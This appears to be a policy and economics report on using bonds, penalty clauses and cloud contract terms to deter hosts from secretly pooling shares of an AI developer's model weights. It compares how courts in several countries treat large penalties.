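To deter a leak, the penalty multiplied by the chance of punishment has to exceed the hosts' gain. Compensating the developer requires a payment that covers its loss, which can be much larger or smaller than the hosts' gain. If two hosts gain $1 billion from a leak that costs the developer $20 billion, and half of such leaks are punished, a total penalty of just over $2 billion deters them but repays only about a tenth of the loss. If they gain $10 billion, the developer loses $5 billion and the chance of punishment is 10 percent, the penalty has to exceed $100 billion, which is 20 times the loss.

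### What a replacement would cost

The most expensive training runs now cost hundreds of millions of dollars, about ten times as much as GPT-4's, according to Dror Poleg's chart of data from the research group Epoch AI. An earlier Epoch AI study found that the cost had grown by a factor of 2.4 a year since 2016 and would pass $1 billion by 2027 if the trend continued. Both figures cover only the hardware and energy for the final run.

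Most of the spending comes before that run. *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026) estimates that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on computing for research and development in 2024, but only about $500 million of that on the final runs of released models. The rest paid for experiments, synthetic data and unreleased models. At the same ratio, a model whose final run cost $800 million would represent about $8 billion of R&D computing.

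A competitor can skip much of that work by learning from whoever did it first. Denain and Wu list publications, rumors and training on a leading model's answers as ways to catch up. They cite Anthropic's statement that the Chinese company MiniMax had extracted more than 13 million exchanges from Claude.

Replacement cost matters for deterrence because it limits what a buyer will pay. A company that could build an equally good model for $2 billion, and could wait for it, has no reason to pay two hosts $10 billion for a stolen one. The limit doesn't apply to a buyer that can't get enough chips for training or needs the model immediately.

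### What the leakers could gain

Anthropic's accounts give a rough ceiling on the commercial gain from theft. Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* that the company took in $17 billion in the third quarter of 2026. Caijing's article on the same filing, *Anthropic第三季度营收170亿美元* (2026), puts its computing and infrastructure costs at about $9.9 billion. That leaves about $7.1 billion for the quarter, or $2.4 billion a month. A thief with the same sales would keep somewhat more, since it would not pay for training, but it could hardly take over all of Anthropic's customers.

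One model family can earn much less than that. OpenAI's GPT-5 models brought in $6.1 billion of the company's roughly $13 billion in revenue in 2025, according to Quantum Zeitgeist's *GPT-5 Margin*. Epoch AI put the gross margin, the share of revenue left after computing costs, at about 30 percent. The models therefore earned about $1.8 billion before salaries, marketing and research.

A stolen model also loses its commercial value quickly, because models that anyone can download soon catch up. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) compared scores on an index that combines many benchmarks. On December 3, the best downloadable model, China's Kimi K3.1 Pro, scored 337. Claude Fable 5.1 had reached that level 93 days earlier, and its successor, Claude Fable 5.2, now leads with 368. On a different index, Epoch AI found an average lag of four months since January 2026. A buyer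 that won't use a Chinese model has to wait longer, since the best downloadable American model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind.

Suppose a stolen model at first earns the hosts $2 billion a month in profit, nearly as much as Anthropic has left after paying for computing, and that this falls steadily to zero as free alternatives catch up. The total is $4 billion if the decline takes four months and $6 billion if it takes six. A gain of $10 billion therefore looks generous for hosts that sell the model or its answers. The figure may be closer to $1 billion, because they would have to hide the model's origin from their customers.

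The lag is a less reliable guide to unreleased models. Raschka noted that laboratories may have reached the same scores earlier with private models. Hosts that received shares of a model before its release could have a longer lead than one estimated from public scores.

A host with its own AI business might gain more. In Habryka's hypothetical about Microsoft, the expected gain from stolen weights was 3 percent of the company's value, or $90 billion for a company worth $3 trillion. But he assumed that 30 percent of the share price depended on having the best model. That is hard to believe if the lead lasts only a few months, unless the thief can use it to gain a more lasting advantage, such as better models of its own. A gain of $100 billion is possible, but most leaks would probably yield far less.

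### Market value and the owner's loss

Anthropic's stock market value is much too high an estimate of what its weights are worth. The company was worth $1.5 trillion at the price of its initial public offering in November 2026, according to *Amazon and Google will own nearly 30% of Anthropic after today’s IPO* (Lichtenberg, 2026). That is about 22 years of revenue at the third-quarter rate, but the company's best model may lose its lead over free alternatives within months.

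Most of that price is for models that investors expect Anthropic to build. Investors are also paying for its staff, customers, computing contracts and cash, which *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026) put at $131 billion. The hosts would get none of these by pooling their shares of the weights.

The stock price is more useful for estimating the owner's loss. If news of a leak lowered Anthropic's value by 1 percent, its shareholders would lose $15 billion. The hosts would not receive that money, but they could profit by betting against the stock beforehand. A leak could also force Anthropic to cut its prices. At its current sales, each 10 percent cut would cost $1.7 billion a quarter. Nolan reported that price cuts that came with new models and discounts in customers' contracts already lowered its revenue by about $600 million between the second and third quarters.

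Anthropic has shown that it will pay to avoid such a loss. It delayed training a new model by more than a month to improve its protection against weight theft, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Says Model-Theft Safeguards Delayed Frontier Training by More Than a Month* (2026). Its quarterly revenue had just grown by $5.4 billion in three months. If the delay postponed all such growth by a month, a later quarter's revenue would be about $1.8 billion lower. The real cost was probably smaller, because Anthropic kept selling its existing models.

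### Harm to everyone else

Nobody can put a useful upper limit on the harm a stolen model might do. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* describes one test in which GLM 5.3, a downloadable model, turned published security fixes for Firefox into working attacks before users had received the fixes, at a cost of roughly $1,000 per attack. A thief could use a more capable model in the same way.

This harm affects how much a developer should spend on tracing and whether it should give outside hosts the weights at all, but not the size of the bond. It also affects who should receive a forfeited bond, since paying it all to the developer would do nothing for people whose computers the thief had attacked.

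### The size of the bonds

The table applies the earlier formulas to a model that two hosts can rebuild. Each cell gives the bond per host, first if both hosts lose their bonds and then if investigators can prove the case against only one.

| Gain that two hosts divide | p = 0.5 | p = 0.1 | p = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|
| $1 billion | $1 billion / $2 billion | $5 billion / $10 billion | $50 billion / $100 billion |
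| $10 billion | $10 billion / $20 billion | $50 billion / $100 billion | $500 billion / $1 trillion |
| $100 billion | $100 billion / $200 billion | $500 billion / $1 trillion | $5 trillion / $10 trillion |

Every amount doubles if each host gets the full gain from its own copy. The range is very wide, and uncertainty about p accounts for half of it. Companies can estimate a model's value from its sales, but nobody has a record of secretly pooled shares from which to estimate how often investigators would trace them.

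The middle of the table, with a gain of $10 billion and p = 0.1, is a reasonable case for a cautious developer. Each host then posts $50 billion if both can be punished, or $100 billion if only one can. The host must either borrow this money or give up what it could have earned with it. At 6 percent a year, a $50 billion bond costs $3 billion a year. The rate could be higher. Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes*, describes financing for Anthropic's chip rent at 9 percent, which would raise the cost to $4.5 billion a year, though cloud companies can probably borrow for less than Anthropic can.

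In a 2-of-3 split, all three hosts have to post bonds, so the bonds total $150 billion and cost $9 billion a year to carry. The hosts would presumably add that cost to their fees. Caijing reported that Anthropic's operating profit, excluding stock-based pay and a charitable program, was about $2.5 billion in the third quarter. At that rate, the added fees would take about nine-tenths of its annual profit.

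The largest hosts could raise the money. Google's revenue was $127.6 billion in the third quarter and Microsoft's was $92.3 billion, so $50 billion is about five weeks of revenue for Google and seven for Microsoft. But they have other uses for their cash. According to Epoch AI's *The finances of AI*, the combined capital spending of Microsoft, Amazon, Google's parent Alphabet, Meta and Oracle was on track to exceed the cash from their operations in the third quarter of 2026. Epoch AI also estimates that a one-gigawatt data center costs $38 billion up front, so each $50 billion bond would tie up enough money to build one and start on another.

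A bond also looks large next to what a host earns from the developer. Anthropic has promised to spend at least $110 billion with Amazon over ten years and about $121.3 billion with Google over a little more than seven, according to Lichtenberg. That averages $11 billion a year for Amazon and $16.5 billion for Google. If Amazon made a 30 percent profit on that spending, it would earn $3.3 billion a year and spend $3 billion of it carrying the bond.

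If a developer used better tracing to raise p from 0.1 to 0.5, each bond would fall from $50 billion to $10 billion, and the carrying cost for three hosts would fall from $9 billion to $1.8 billion a year. It would therefore be worth spending up to $7.2 billion a year on that tracing.

### Bonds that honest hosts get back

In 1974, Becker and the economist George Stigler suggested a way to make deposits cheaper for honest people. Police officers and other enforcers who might take bribes would each pay an entry fee equal to the temptation of the job. They would receive the interest on it every year as extra pay and get the fee back when they retired, but would lose it if they were caught taking a bribe.

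A host's bond could work the same way. An independent custodian could invest the $50 billion in government bonds and pay the interest to the host. If the government bonds yield 4 percent and the host's cost of capital is 6 percent, the net carrying cost is 2 percent, or $1 billion a year instead of $3 billion. The developer could cover this cost for three hosts with $3 billion a year in extra fees, which is between 4 and 5 percent of Anthropic's revenue at the third-quarter rate.

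The gain determines how large the bond has to be, but the custodian must also hold it for as long as tracing a leak would take. Otherwise, hosts could collect their bonds before they used the copy. A stolen model might earn money for only six months, while investigators might need three years to find out who leaked it.

Lin and colleagues propose charging hosts for every round in which the leaked capability works, instead of forecasting the gain in advance. If the expected charge is at least as large as the most that any round is worth, it deters a leak however long the capability lasts. If hosts could earn at most $2 billion a month and p = 0.1, the charge would be $20 billion for each month of use. A single bond would still have to cover the total charge, and the developer would have to prove when the hosts had stopped using the model.

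A returnable bond would also give the developer a strong reason to claim a leak falsely if it stood to collect $100 billion from two hosts, nearly six times Anthropic's quarterly revenue. Hosts would therefore want a third party to judge the evidence and part of the money to go to someone other than the developer, perhaps to a fund for people harmed by the stolen model.

### What to use as collateral

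Cash and government bonds keep their value after a leak, but they tie up the most money. tBTC's ether bonds had the same drawback earlier, on a far smaller scale. A host could instead obtain a letter of credit, in which a bank promises to pay if the host breaks the rules. At an annual fee of 1 percent, a $50 billion letter would cost $500 million a year. But the bank would count the promise against how much it would lend the host, and a group of banks would probably have to share a risk of that size.

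A host could set aside its own newly issued shares at almost no cost, but they would fall in value on news that it had stolen a customer's model. If the developer expected a 20 percent fall, it would have to ask for $62.5 billion in shares to secure $50 billion. A host that pledged data centers instead could keep using them, but their chips age quickly and other customers may be running work on them.

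Shares in the developer are more promising collateral, because some hosts already own them. Lichtenberg reported that, at the offering price, Amazon's 14.6 percent of Anthropic was worth about $161 billion and Google's 13.4 percent about $147 billion. Either company could pledge $50 billion of these shares without raising money. Giving up the right to sell them would have a cost, but probably a smaller one than borrowing. The share price might fall after a leak, so the developer would again have to ask for more than $50 billion.

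### What hosts already stand to lose

Even without a pledge, owning part of a developer works somewhat like a bond. As with THORChain's token, the owner loses money if a leak lowers the value of the stake, and nobody has to prove who was responsible.

Suppose Amazon and Google consider pooling their shares of a model for a joint gain of $10 billion, and expect the leak to lower Anthropic's value by 2 percent. Together they would lose about $6.2 billion on their Anthropic stock, whether or not anyone traced the leak. Bonds then have to offset only the remaining $3.8 billion of gain, so with p = 0.1 each host needs to post about $19 billion instead of $50 billion. If they expected a 3.3 percent fall, they would need no bond.

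The assumed fall in Anthropic's value is the weak point, because investors may never learn of the leak if a host uses the weights in secret. Anthropic's value would then fall only to the extent that the host takes business from it. Google would bear 13.4 percent of that damage, so the damage would have to be about 7.5 times Google's gain to make the theft unprofitable.

A host can also sell its stock. The stock that Amazon and Google hold carries no vote, but Anthropic's *Form S-1* (2026) says it generally converts to ordinary voting stock when its owner sells it to an unaffiliated buyer. Selling $161 billion of stock would be slow and conspicuous, but hosts that had secretly copied their shares of the weights could sell gradually. Pledging the stock would prevent this. Amazon also holds convertible notes that, according to Lichtenberg, could add about $128 billion of stock at the offering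 price. This stock would be harder to sell quickly.

Some hosts have less at stake. Microsoft took part in a private sale of $26 billion in Anthropic stock. Google bought about $10 billion of it, so Microsoft bought at most about $16 billion, and a 2 percent fall would cost it at most about $320 million on that stock. Two hosts with small holdings would therefore lose little by pooling their shares of the weights, even if the potential loss on larger holdings deterred Amazon and Google.

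The prospect of losing future business is another informal bond. If Anthropic stopped using Amazon, the lost profit on $110 billion of promised spending would be $33 billion at a 30 percent margin, before discounting. But Anthropic has to pay "regardless of actual usage", so it would still owe the money unless its contract let it cancel after a theft. Amazon could also rent the machines to someone else, perhaps for more. Nolan reported that computing power is scarce enough that short-term contracts cost Anthropic significantly more than long-term ones.

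Anthropic would also find it hard to carry out the threat. About 44 percent of its revenue in the first nine months of 2026 came through the cloud companies' marketplaces, according to Lichtenberg, so leaving one of those companies would mean losing customers as well as chips. The threat weakens further as a contract nears its end, because the host has less business left to lose.

Reputation may be worth more than any single contract, since a cloud company holds confidential data for many customers. If proof of theft cost Google 1 percent of one year's total revenue, it would lose about $5 billion. Customers don't need as much proof as a court does, so they might leave on strong suspicion. That makes a guilty host more likely to be punished, but an innocent one might suffer too.

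Developers can't safely count everything a host stands to lose at full value. Lin and colleagues recommend using a high estimate of the gain from a leak and a low estimate of the penalty to be confident that leaking would be unprofitable. By that standard, stock that a host can freely sell and business that it can easily replace should count for very little.

### Buyers who would pay more

A state may want the weights for reasons that have little to do with sales. An intelligence agency could use a model to find and exploit software flaws, so harming third parties would be the purpose of the theft. It might not be willing to wait three months for a free model of similar quality. A state that cannot get enough chips to train a frontier model also cannot compare the price with the cost of training its own. RAND treats high-priority operations by states as a threat that developers have to consider,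 even though companies seldom discuss it.

Such a buyer can stop a bond from deterring the hosts by promising to repay it if they lose it. If each of two hosts has posted $50 billion, the state would owe them $100 billion if both lost their bonds. But with p = 0.1, it would expect to pay only $10 billion, plus whatever the hosts wanted for taking part. Bonds large enough to make theft unprofitable for hosts who would gain $10 billion therefore may not deter a buyer who values the weights at more than about $10 billion.

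A rival developer could reach the same conclusion if it believed that a temporary lead might decide the whole race. Mowshowitz reads Anthropic's filing as a plan to have AI improve its own successors and a warning that the company will lose to its rivals if it doesn't achieve this. If a rival thought that stolen weights would raise its chance of becoming a $1.5 trillion company by 10 percentage points, the weights would be worth $150 billion to it. With p = 0.1, two hosts acting on its behalf would each need a bond of $750 billion, which is nearly six quarters of Google's entire revenue.

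## Would a court enforce a penalty large enough to deter?

Because many leaks go untraced, a penalty that deters may have to be many times the loss from a single leak. English and American courts refuse to enforce a contract term that punishes instead of compensating, and judges in many other countries can reduce an excessive penalty. A developer could therefore prove its case against a host and still collect only part of the agreed sum.

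Suppose a hosting contract requires a host to pay $10 billion if the developer proves that the host pooled its share. When they sign, the parties estimate that a leak would cost the developer $1 billion and that investigators would trace one leak in ten. The expected payment per leak is $1 billion, the same as the loss. But a court sees only a traced leak, for which the payment is ten times the damage. Lawyers call a sum fixed in advance "liquidated damages" if it is enforceable and a "penalty" if it is not.

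### England: is there a legitimate interest?

The rule against penalties began with bonds. In sixteenth-century England, people guaranteed a promise by signing a bond for a large sum, which lapsed if they kept the promise. If they broke it, the bondholder could sue for the whole sum without proving any loss. Judges later treated these bonds only as security for the real loss. Neuberger and Sumption (2015) recounted this history in the UK Supreme Court's review of the rule, *Cavendish Square Holding BV v Talal El Makdessi*. They called the rule an "ancient, haphazardly constructed edifice" but declined to abolish it.

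The leading case until then was *Dunlop* (1915). A tire maker had supplied a garage on condition that it paid £5 for every tire it sold below the list price. One judge, Lord Dunedin, proposed four tests:

- A sum is a penalty if it is extravagant compared with the greatest loss that could conceivably follow from the breach.
- It is a penalty if the breach is a failure to pay money and the sum is larger than the debt.
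- It is presumably a penalty if the same sum is due for both trivial and serious breaches.
- It can be valid even if nobody could have estimated the loss precisely.

The £5 sum was valid even though Dunlop lost nothing directly when a garage sold one tire too cheaply. Another judge, Lord Atkinson, reasoned that Dunlop had to consider its whole trade, which widespread undercutting would have damaged.

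Neuberger and Sumption turned that reasoning into a general test. A term is a penalty if it burdens the party in breach "out of all proportion to any legitimate interest" the other side has in performance. The other side may use the term to deter a breach, but not simply to punish one. If well-advised parties of similar bargaining power negotiated the term, judges strongly presume that it is legitimate. They assess it as of the day of signing. If it fails the test, the developer gets only the ordinary damages it can prove.

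The facts of *Cavendish* are encouraging for developers. Makdessi, the founder of an advertising group, sold part of it and promised not to compete. He broke that promise and lost the right to as much as $44 million of the price, about 88 times the $500,000 for which the company settled its own claim against him. The court upheld the term because the buyer had paid largely for goodwill, which depended on his loyalty.

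A developer has a similar interest in the loyalty of its hosts, since no payment can make leaked weights secret again. But the court treated Makdessi's loss as a price adjustment, not damages. For an ordinary damages clause like the one in the example, Neuberger and Sumption expected that the enforcing party's legitimate interest would rarely go beyond compensation. Neither *Dunlop* nor *Cavendish* involved a sum multiplied to account for undetected breaches. A developer could extend Lord Atkinson's argument from all of Dunlop's sales to all possible leaks, but the host would answer that it should not pay for leaks by others.

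### The United States: is it a reasonable estimate?

American contract law varies by state, but many courts follow the Restatement (Second) of Contracts, a summary of the law. Under section 356 (reproduced in Trans-Lex's *American Restatement 2nd of the Law of Contracts*), agreed damages must be reasonable in light of the anticipated or actual loss and the difficulty of proving it. The Washington Court of Appeals (1989) quoted an official comment that the aim of contract remedies is "compensatory, not punitive".

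*Lake River Corp. v. Carborundum Co.* (1985) shows how strictly courts can apply such a test. Carborundum had promised to send Lake River 22,500 tons of abrasive powder for bagging and to pay the full bagging price for any shortfall. It sent 12,000 tons, and Lake River demanded $241,000 for the rest. The federal judge Richard Posner calculated that this payment would bring Lake River's total profit to about $260,000, compared with the $107,000 it had expected from the completed contract, because it no longer had to bag the missing powder. He held that the term was a penalty under Illinois law, which treats doubtful cases as penalties. Lake River could still claim its actual damages.

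By this standard, a $10 billion penalty for an estimated loss of $1 billion would almost certainly fail. Writing the multiplier into the contract would not help. In Texas, a promise to pay a multiple of actual damages fails both parts of the legal test, according to Alexi's *Are liquidated damages clauses enforceable in Texas*. Such a promise works only if someone can calculate the loss, so the parties can't justify it by saying the loss is hard to estimate.

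A developer could defend a large sum as compensation if it kept forecasts from before the contract was signed that justify a higher estimate of its loss. For example, at Anthropic's current sales, a leak that forced it to cut prices by 10 percent for a year and a half would cost it about $10 billion. The developer should also reserve the large sum for pooling shares, set smaller sums for lapses such as missing access logs, and reduce all of them as the model ages.

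Compensation alone can deter a leak that costs the developer far more than it earns the host. If one leak in ten leads to payment, the developer's loss has to be at least ten times the host's gain. The penalty rule weakens deterrence when the gain is closer to the loss, as it may be for a host that wants the weights for its own AI business.

### France, Germany and China: how much should the judge cut?

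A French court can reduce an agreed penalty that is "manifestly excessive", even if nobody asks it to. Article 1231-5 of the civil code, in the French Ministry of Justice's translation, has no exception for companies, and the parties can't contract out of it. The court can't go below the creditor's real loss, according to a ministerial answer to the Assemblée nationale about an earlier version of the article. The court can leave the penalty unchanged without explaining why, according to the Association of Corporate Counsel's *Assessing judges adjustment power over liquidated damages clauses Europe*. In the example, the host would owe between $1 billion and $10 billion.

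German courts can also reduce disproportionate penalties, but not those that merchants, including trading companies, promise in the course of business. The Bundesgerichtshof, Germany's highest civil court, restated both rules in *Vertragsstrafe im Wohnungseigentum wegen Bauzeitüberschreitung bei Ausübung eines Ausbaurechts* (2025), a dispute over a late roof conversion.

Companies still have some protection against excessive penalties. Rieble (2009), in *"Kinderwärmekissen" und Vertragsstrafendogmatik*, describes two companies that had promised to pay 15,000 marks for every children's heating pad they sold in breach of an agreement. The pads cost about 13.50 marks each. The companies sold some 7,000 before the permitted sales period began, so they owed more than €53 million. In 2008 the Bundesgerichtshof cut this to at most €200,000 under the general duty of good faith. It suggested that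 a merchant might have to pay up to twice what would be appropriate for anyone else. Rieble called that formula absurd because it restored the protection that the law denies to merchants. He would have declared the whole promise void as immoral.

The penalty in the hosting contract is ten times the loss, while the heating-pad penalty was over a thousand times the pads' price. A German court would therefore have much less reason to intervene. If it did intervene and considered $4 billion appropriate, the host might still owe $8 billion.

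However, the developer would have to negotiate the clause individually. In standard business terms, the Bundesgerichtshof (2016) requires a fixed penalty to be fair even for the least serious typical breach. The Bundesgerichtshof (2017) rejected a claim for only €2,500 between two merchants because the sum was disproportionate.

Under article 585 of China's civil code, a court can reduce agreed damages that are excessively higher than the loss, and merchants have no blanket exception. In a 2023 interpretation, the Supreme People's Court treated anything more than 30 percent above the loss as generally excessive, but said that courts should generally not reduce the sum for a party that broke the contract in bad faith. In the example, a careless host would owe at most about $1.3 billion, while a host that deliberately pooled its share might owe the full $10 billion.

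| Law that governs the contract | Likely payment for a proven, deliberate leak |
|---|---|
| England | $10 billion if the court accepts the developer's interest in secrecy; otherwise the loss it can prove |
| Most US states | The loss the developer can prove, about $1 billion |
| France | Between $1 billion and $10 billion, as the judge decides |
| Germany, for a negotiated contract between companies | $10 billion or somewhat less |
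| China | Probably $10 billion |

These amounts apply only if no standard cap on liability does, and they leave out the chance that the court decides differently. If a host thinks an English court is equally likely to enforce the agreed $10 billion or to award $1 billion, it expects to pay $5.5 billion after a proven leak. When investigators trace only one leak in ten, the expected payment per leak falls to $550 million, about half the loss. Raising the agreed sum might not help, because the court would then be more likely to refuse to enforce it.

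### Should courts enforce such penalties?

Posner was skeptical of the rule against penalties that he applied in *Lake River*, but he gave the usual economic argument for it. Suppose breaking a contract would cost one party $12,000 and earn the other an extra $20,000. If the party that breaks the contract pays $12,000 in damages, it is still $8,000 better off and nobody is worse off. A $25,000 penalty would prevent this improvement by making the breach unprofitable. On this view, compensatory damages already deter any breach that costs the victim more than the other party gains.

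But Posner thought that large companies could weigh this cost before agreeing to a penalty. Accepting one also makes a company's promise more credible, which may persuade the other side to sign. He found it odd for courts to protect big corporations from their own bargains, but as a federal judge he left any change in the law to the Illinois courts.

The argument that compensation is enough assumes that the victim will discover the breach and prove it. Suppose that a host gains $500 million from a leak that costs the developer $1 billion. If only one leak in ten leads to payment, ordinary damages cost the host an expected $100 million. The host profits from the leak even though the two companies together are $500 million worse off. A $10 billion payment raises the host's expected cost to $1 billion, which equals the developer's loss. If the weights are worth more than that to the host, it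 can still offer to buy a license.

Courts still have reasons to hesitate before enforcing a large penalty. Neuberger and Sumption pointed out that nearly all major Western legal systems control penalties in some way, because the law generally doesn't give one party a remedy that harms the other far more than any legitimate interest justifies. Posner mentioned the risk that a large penalty bankrupts a company and hurts its other creditors, though he gave it little weight. For secret-shared weights, a more serious concern is that a larger penalty does more harm to a wrongly accused host and gives the developer more reason to make a false claim.

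Letting judges reduce a penalty, as France does, may be better than refusing to enforce it. *The Penalty Clause Bias*, a comparison of American and European law, recommends this for the United States, where judges can already reduce excessive punitive damages.

### Taking the money first

A developer may prefer an arrangement that gives it the money before any dispute reaches court. The host then has to sue to get it back, but in most cases the penalty rule still applies.

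| Arrangement | What the developer needs to get or keep the money | How the host could recover it |
|---|---|---|
| Deposit | A claim of breach, unless a custodian requires more | Sue for its return |
| Standby letter of credit | The documents listed in the letter | Sue the developer after the bank has paid |
| Surety bond | Proof of breach that satisfies the surety or a court | Dispute the claim before the surety pays |
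| Deferred fee | Nothing at first, since it simply withholds payment | Sue for the fee, which forces the developer to prove the breach |
| Arbitration | Evidence that convinces the arbitrators | Ask a court to set the award aside, on narrow grounds |
| Slashing | Evidence that the software accepts | Sue whoever received the money |

English law treats a forfeited deposit as a penalty if the amount is excessive. Neuberger and Sumption cited a land sale in Jamaica in which the seller could not keep a 25 percent deposit because the custom was 10 percent. Similarly, under the US rule for sales of goods, a seller can keep a forfeited payment only if it is reasonable as liquidated damages, according to the Hawaii State Legislature's *Comments to Official Text*. A California rule excuses some forfeitures after full compensation, but Daily Journal's *Liquidated damages clauses* notes that it doesn't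 help anyone whose breach was willful or fraudulent. A host that deliberately pooled its share therefore could not use the rule.

A bank that issues a letter of credit has to pay when it receives the right documents, even if the host denies any breach. A court will normally stop the payment only for clear fraud. The letter might require just a signed statement from the developer, or it might require an arbitrator's finding, which protects an innocent host but takes longer. The developer may have to repay some of the money later. In a 1998 case about a late shipment of sugar, the English Court of Appeal held that a buyer who had called in a similar guarantee must return anything above its actual loss.

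With a surety bond, an insurer or other surety promises to pay if the host breaks the contract, and then recovers the money from the host. Under section 356 of the Restatement, a penalty in a bond is enforceable only up to the amount of the loss, so a $10 billion bond would pay about $1 billion in the example. LexPlug's *City of Rye v. Public Service Mutual Insurance* describes a New York case in which the city had required a $100,000 bond from builders, who then finished more than 500 days late. The city collected nothing because the record did not show that the amount was reasonably related to any harm. Casebriefs adds that such penalties must be authorized by statute. Legislators could therefore allow hosts' bonds to impose penalties larger than the loss, which a private contract can't do.

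*Cavendish* probably makes deferred fees the best option under English law. The developer could pay a basic fee every month and a further sum after several years if the host has kept its share secret. A host that pooled its share would not earn the further sum. To put $10 billion at stake, Anthropic could hold back $2 billion a year for five years, about an eighth of what it has agreed to spend with Google. The amount at stake would start small, and the host could still collect it if investigators traced the leak too late. The condition should also be narrow. Neuberger and Sumption contrasted Makdessi's contract with one that let a builder withhold everything it owed a subcontractor after any breach, a term judges had considered penal.

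In English law, the penalty rule applies only to breaches of contract, so a developer could permit hosts to pool their shares for a fee of $10 billion instead of forbidding it. Judges would check whether the fee was a disguised penalty, and Australia's highest court has extended the rule to some payments that don't depend on a breach. Permitting pooling could also ruin any claim that a host stole the weights.

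Arbitrators normally apply the law that the contract names, including its rule on penalties, so the choice of law still matters. The advantage of arbitration is that most countries have agreed to enforce foreign awards, with few exceptions. In 2016 an English judge enforced a Swiss award against the Italian football club Palermo even though the award included a penalty. A developer might therefore choose German law and arbitration. The arbitrators would still need evidence, and they have little power to get it from outsiders such as a bank or a former technician.

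Slashing, or automatic confiscation, moves the money fastest, but a host could still argue in court that it was a penalty or that the software got the facts wrong. The host knows whom to sue if the developer received the money, but even an innocent host may have no practical way to recover money that the protocol destroyed or divided among anonymous users. Under Germany's ordinary rule, nobody can ask for a reduction after paying a penalty (Forum Verlag, *Wirksame Vereinbarung von Vertragsstrafen*, 2021), but it is unclear whether confiscation by software would count as paying.

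German law also distinguishes contract penalties from the fines that an association imposes on its members. Judges can check whether such a fine followed the association's rules and was not obviously unfair, but they can't reduce it under the ordinary rule. A network of hosts might try to qualify as an association, but the Bundesgerichtshof noted in its 2025 ruling that an association has to decide on each fine separately. The court classified a fixed sum that fell due automatically as a contract penalty, and slashing looks more like that than like an association's fine.

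Confiscating every host's bond after a leak would be even harder to defend. Rieble argues that a penalty must depend on the debtor's own fault, and that a promise to pay for the conduct of someone the debtor can't influence is really a guarantee. Hosts could guarantee each other's conduct, but they would then be insuring the developer against their competitors' dishonesty, and would probably charge a high price for it.

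## What must a cloud host pay under today's contracts?

A developer's claim against a host that pools its share of the weights with other hosts' starts with their contract. Standard cloud contracts set no penalty for a leak, and they cap what the host owes, usually at the fees the customer paid over the previous twelve months. They also exclude lost profits, which would probably make up most of the developer's loss. These protections usually still apply if the host was careless, but may not if it deliberately stole the weights.

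### The standard terms

AWS, Amazon's cloud business, updated its customer agreement in June 2026 (AWS, 2026). Google revised its cloud terms in October 2025 (Google, 2025), and its change log lists no later changes to the liability section. Microsoft has several agreements in circulation. Its Azure website carries an Online Subscription Agreement dated March 2019. The Microsoft Customer Agreement has wider exceptions in a version attached to a British public contract, but an amendment in that version ran until July 2024, so newer customers may have different terms.

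| | AWS | Google | Microsoft, 2019 agreement | Microsoft, Customer Agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Liability cap | 12 months' fees for the services at fault | 12 months' fees for Google Cloud Platform | 12 months' fees for the service | 12 months' fees for the product |
| Excluded losses | Indirect losses; the value of the customer's content; lost profits, revenue, customers, opportunities and goodwill | Indirect losses; lost profits, revenue, savings and goodwill | Indirect losses; lost profits, revenue and business information | The same, plus lost savings |
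| Exceptions | Some third-party claims; liability that the law doesn't allow AWS to limit; for EU accounts, gross negligence and willful misconduct | Fraud; infringement of intellectual property, including trade secrets; some third-party claims; liability that the law doesn't allow Google to limit | Violation of intellectual property; some third-party claims | Willful misconduct; gross negligence; violation of intellectual property; breach of confidentiality, except for customer data; some third-party claims |
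| Host's security duty | "Reasonable and appropriate measures" to help secure content | Technical, organizational and physical measures; reasonable care against disclosure | Only what the agreement or the law expressly requires | Reasonable steps to protect confidential information |
| Customer's responsibility | Its content, and securing and backing it up | Its account, passwords and users | The content of its data, and its login details | Its users' access and conduct |

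AWS promises to use a customer's content only to run the service or obey the law, and not to disclose it to third parties for any other reason. Google makes a similar commitment about customer data. Pooling shares would clearly break these promises, so a developer with evidence of it would have little trouble showing a breach, and the dispute would be about how much the host owes.

A host's carelessness is harder to prove. AWS provides its services "as is" and does not warrant that content will be secure. It tells customers to protect their own content, for example by encrypting it. If an intruder copied readable weights from an AWS machine, AWS could argue that the developer had failed to protect them. That argument would be weaker if the developer had split its weights.

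The developer also can't punish AWS by withholding payment, because customers must pay AWS's fees without deducting anything they claim AWS owes them. The deferred fees described in the previous section would need a different contract.

### Direct and consequential losses

Lawyers trace the difference between direct and consequential damages to *Hadley v Baxendale*, an English case from 1854. A mill stood idle because a carrier was late in delivering the mill's broken crankshaft to the engineers who were to make a new one. The court refused to make the carrier pay for the lost profits, because a broken shaft did not normally stop a mill and nobody had told the carrier that this one would. Direct losses are those that a breach ordinarily causes. Consequential losses arise from the victim's particular circumstances, and the party that broke the contract owes them only if it could have foreseen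 them when it signed.

After a leak of weights, the cost of investigating, moving to new hosts and splitting the next model among them would probably count as direct damages. It is less clear that the loss of a commercial lead would. The amount depends on the developer's customers, its prices and how soon rivals would have caught up anyway, so a host would call this loss consequential. The developer could answer that it hired several hosts solely to keep the weights secret, and that they all knew this. New York's highest court accepted a comparable argument in 2014, when it treated a distributor's lost resale profits as direct damages because resale was the essence of the contract.

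The standard terms exclude a developer's lost profits even if they count as direct losses. AWS and Google list lost profits separately from indirect losses in their exclusions, and the Microsoft Customer Agreement excludes them "whether direct or indirect". AWS also excludes liability for the value of the customer's content, which includes model weights. The developer can't easily claim the cost of training either, because it still has the weights.

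### A leak that costs $50 billion

Suppose a developer spends $10 billion a year with a host, somewhat less than Anthropic's average yearly commitment to Amazon. The host causes a leak that costs the developer $50 billion. Of this, $48 billion is lost profit and goodwill, and $2 billion is the direct cost of investigating the leak and moving to new hosts.

| Terms that apply | Most the developer can recover | Share of its loss |
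|---|---|---|
| No cap and no exclusions | $50 billion | 100% |
| Cap of 12 months' fees | $10 billion | 20% |
| Cap, and no lost profits or goodwill | $2 billion | 4% |

The exclusion reduces the host's liability more than the cap does. After lost profits are excluded, the remaining $2 billion is well below the cap, so doubling the cap would not increase what the host owes.

A host that gained $5 billion from the leak and was certain to be caught would still be $3 billion ahead after paying. With a 10 percent chance of having to pay, it would expect to pay only $200 million.

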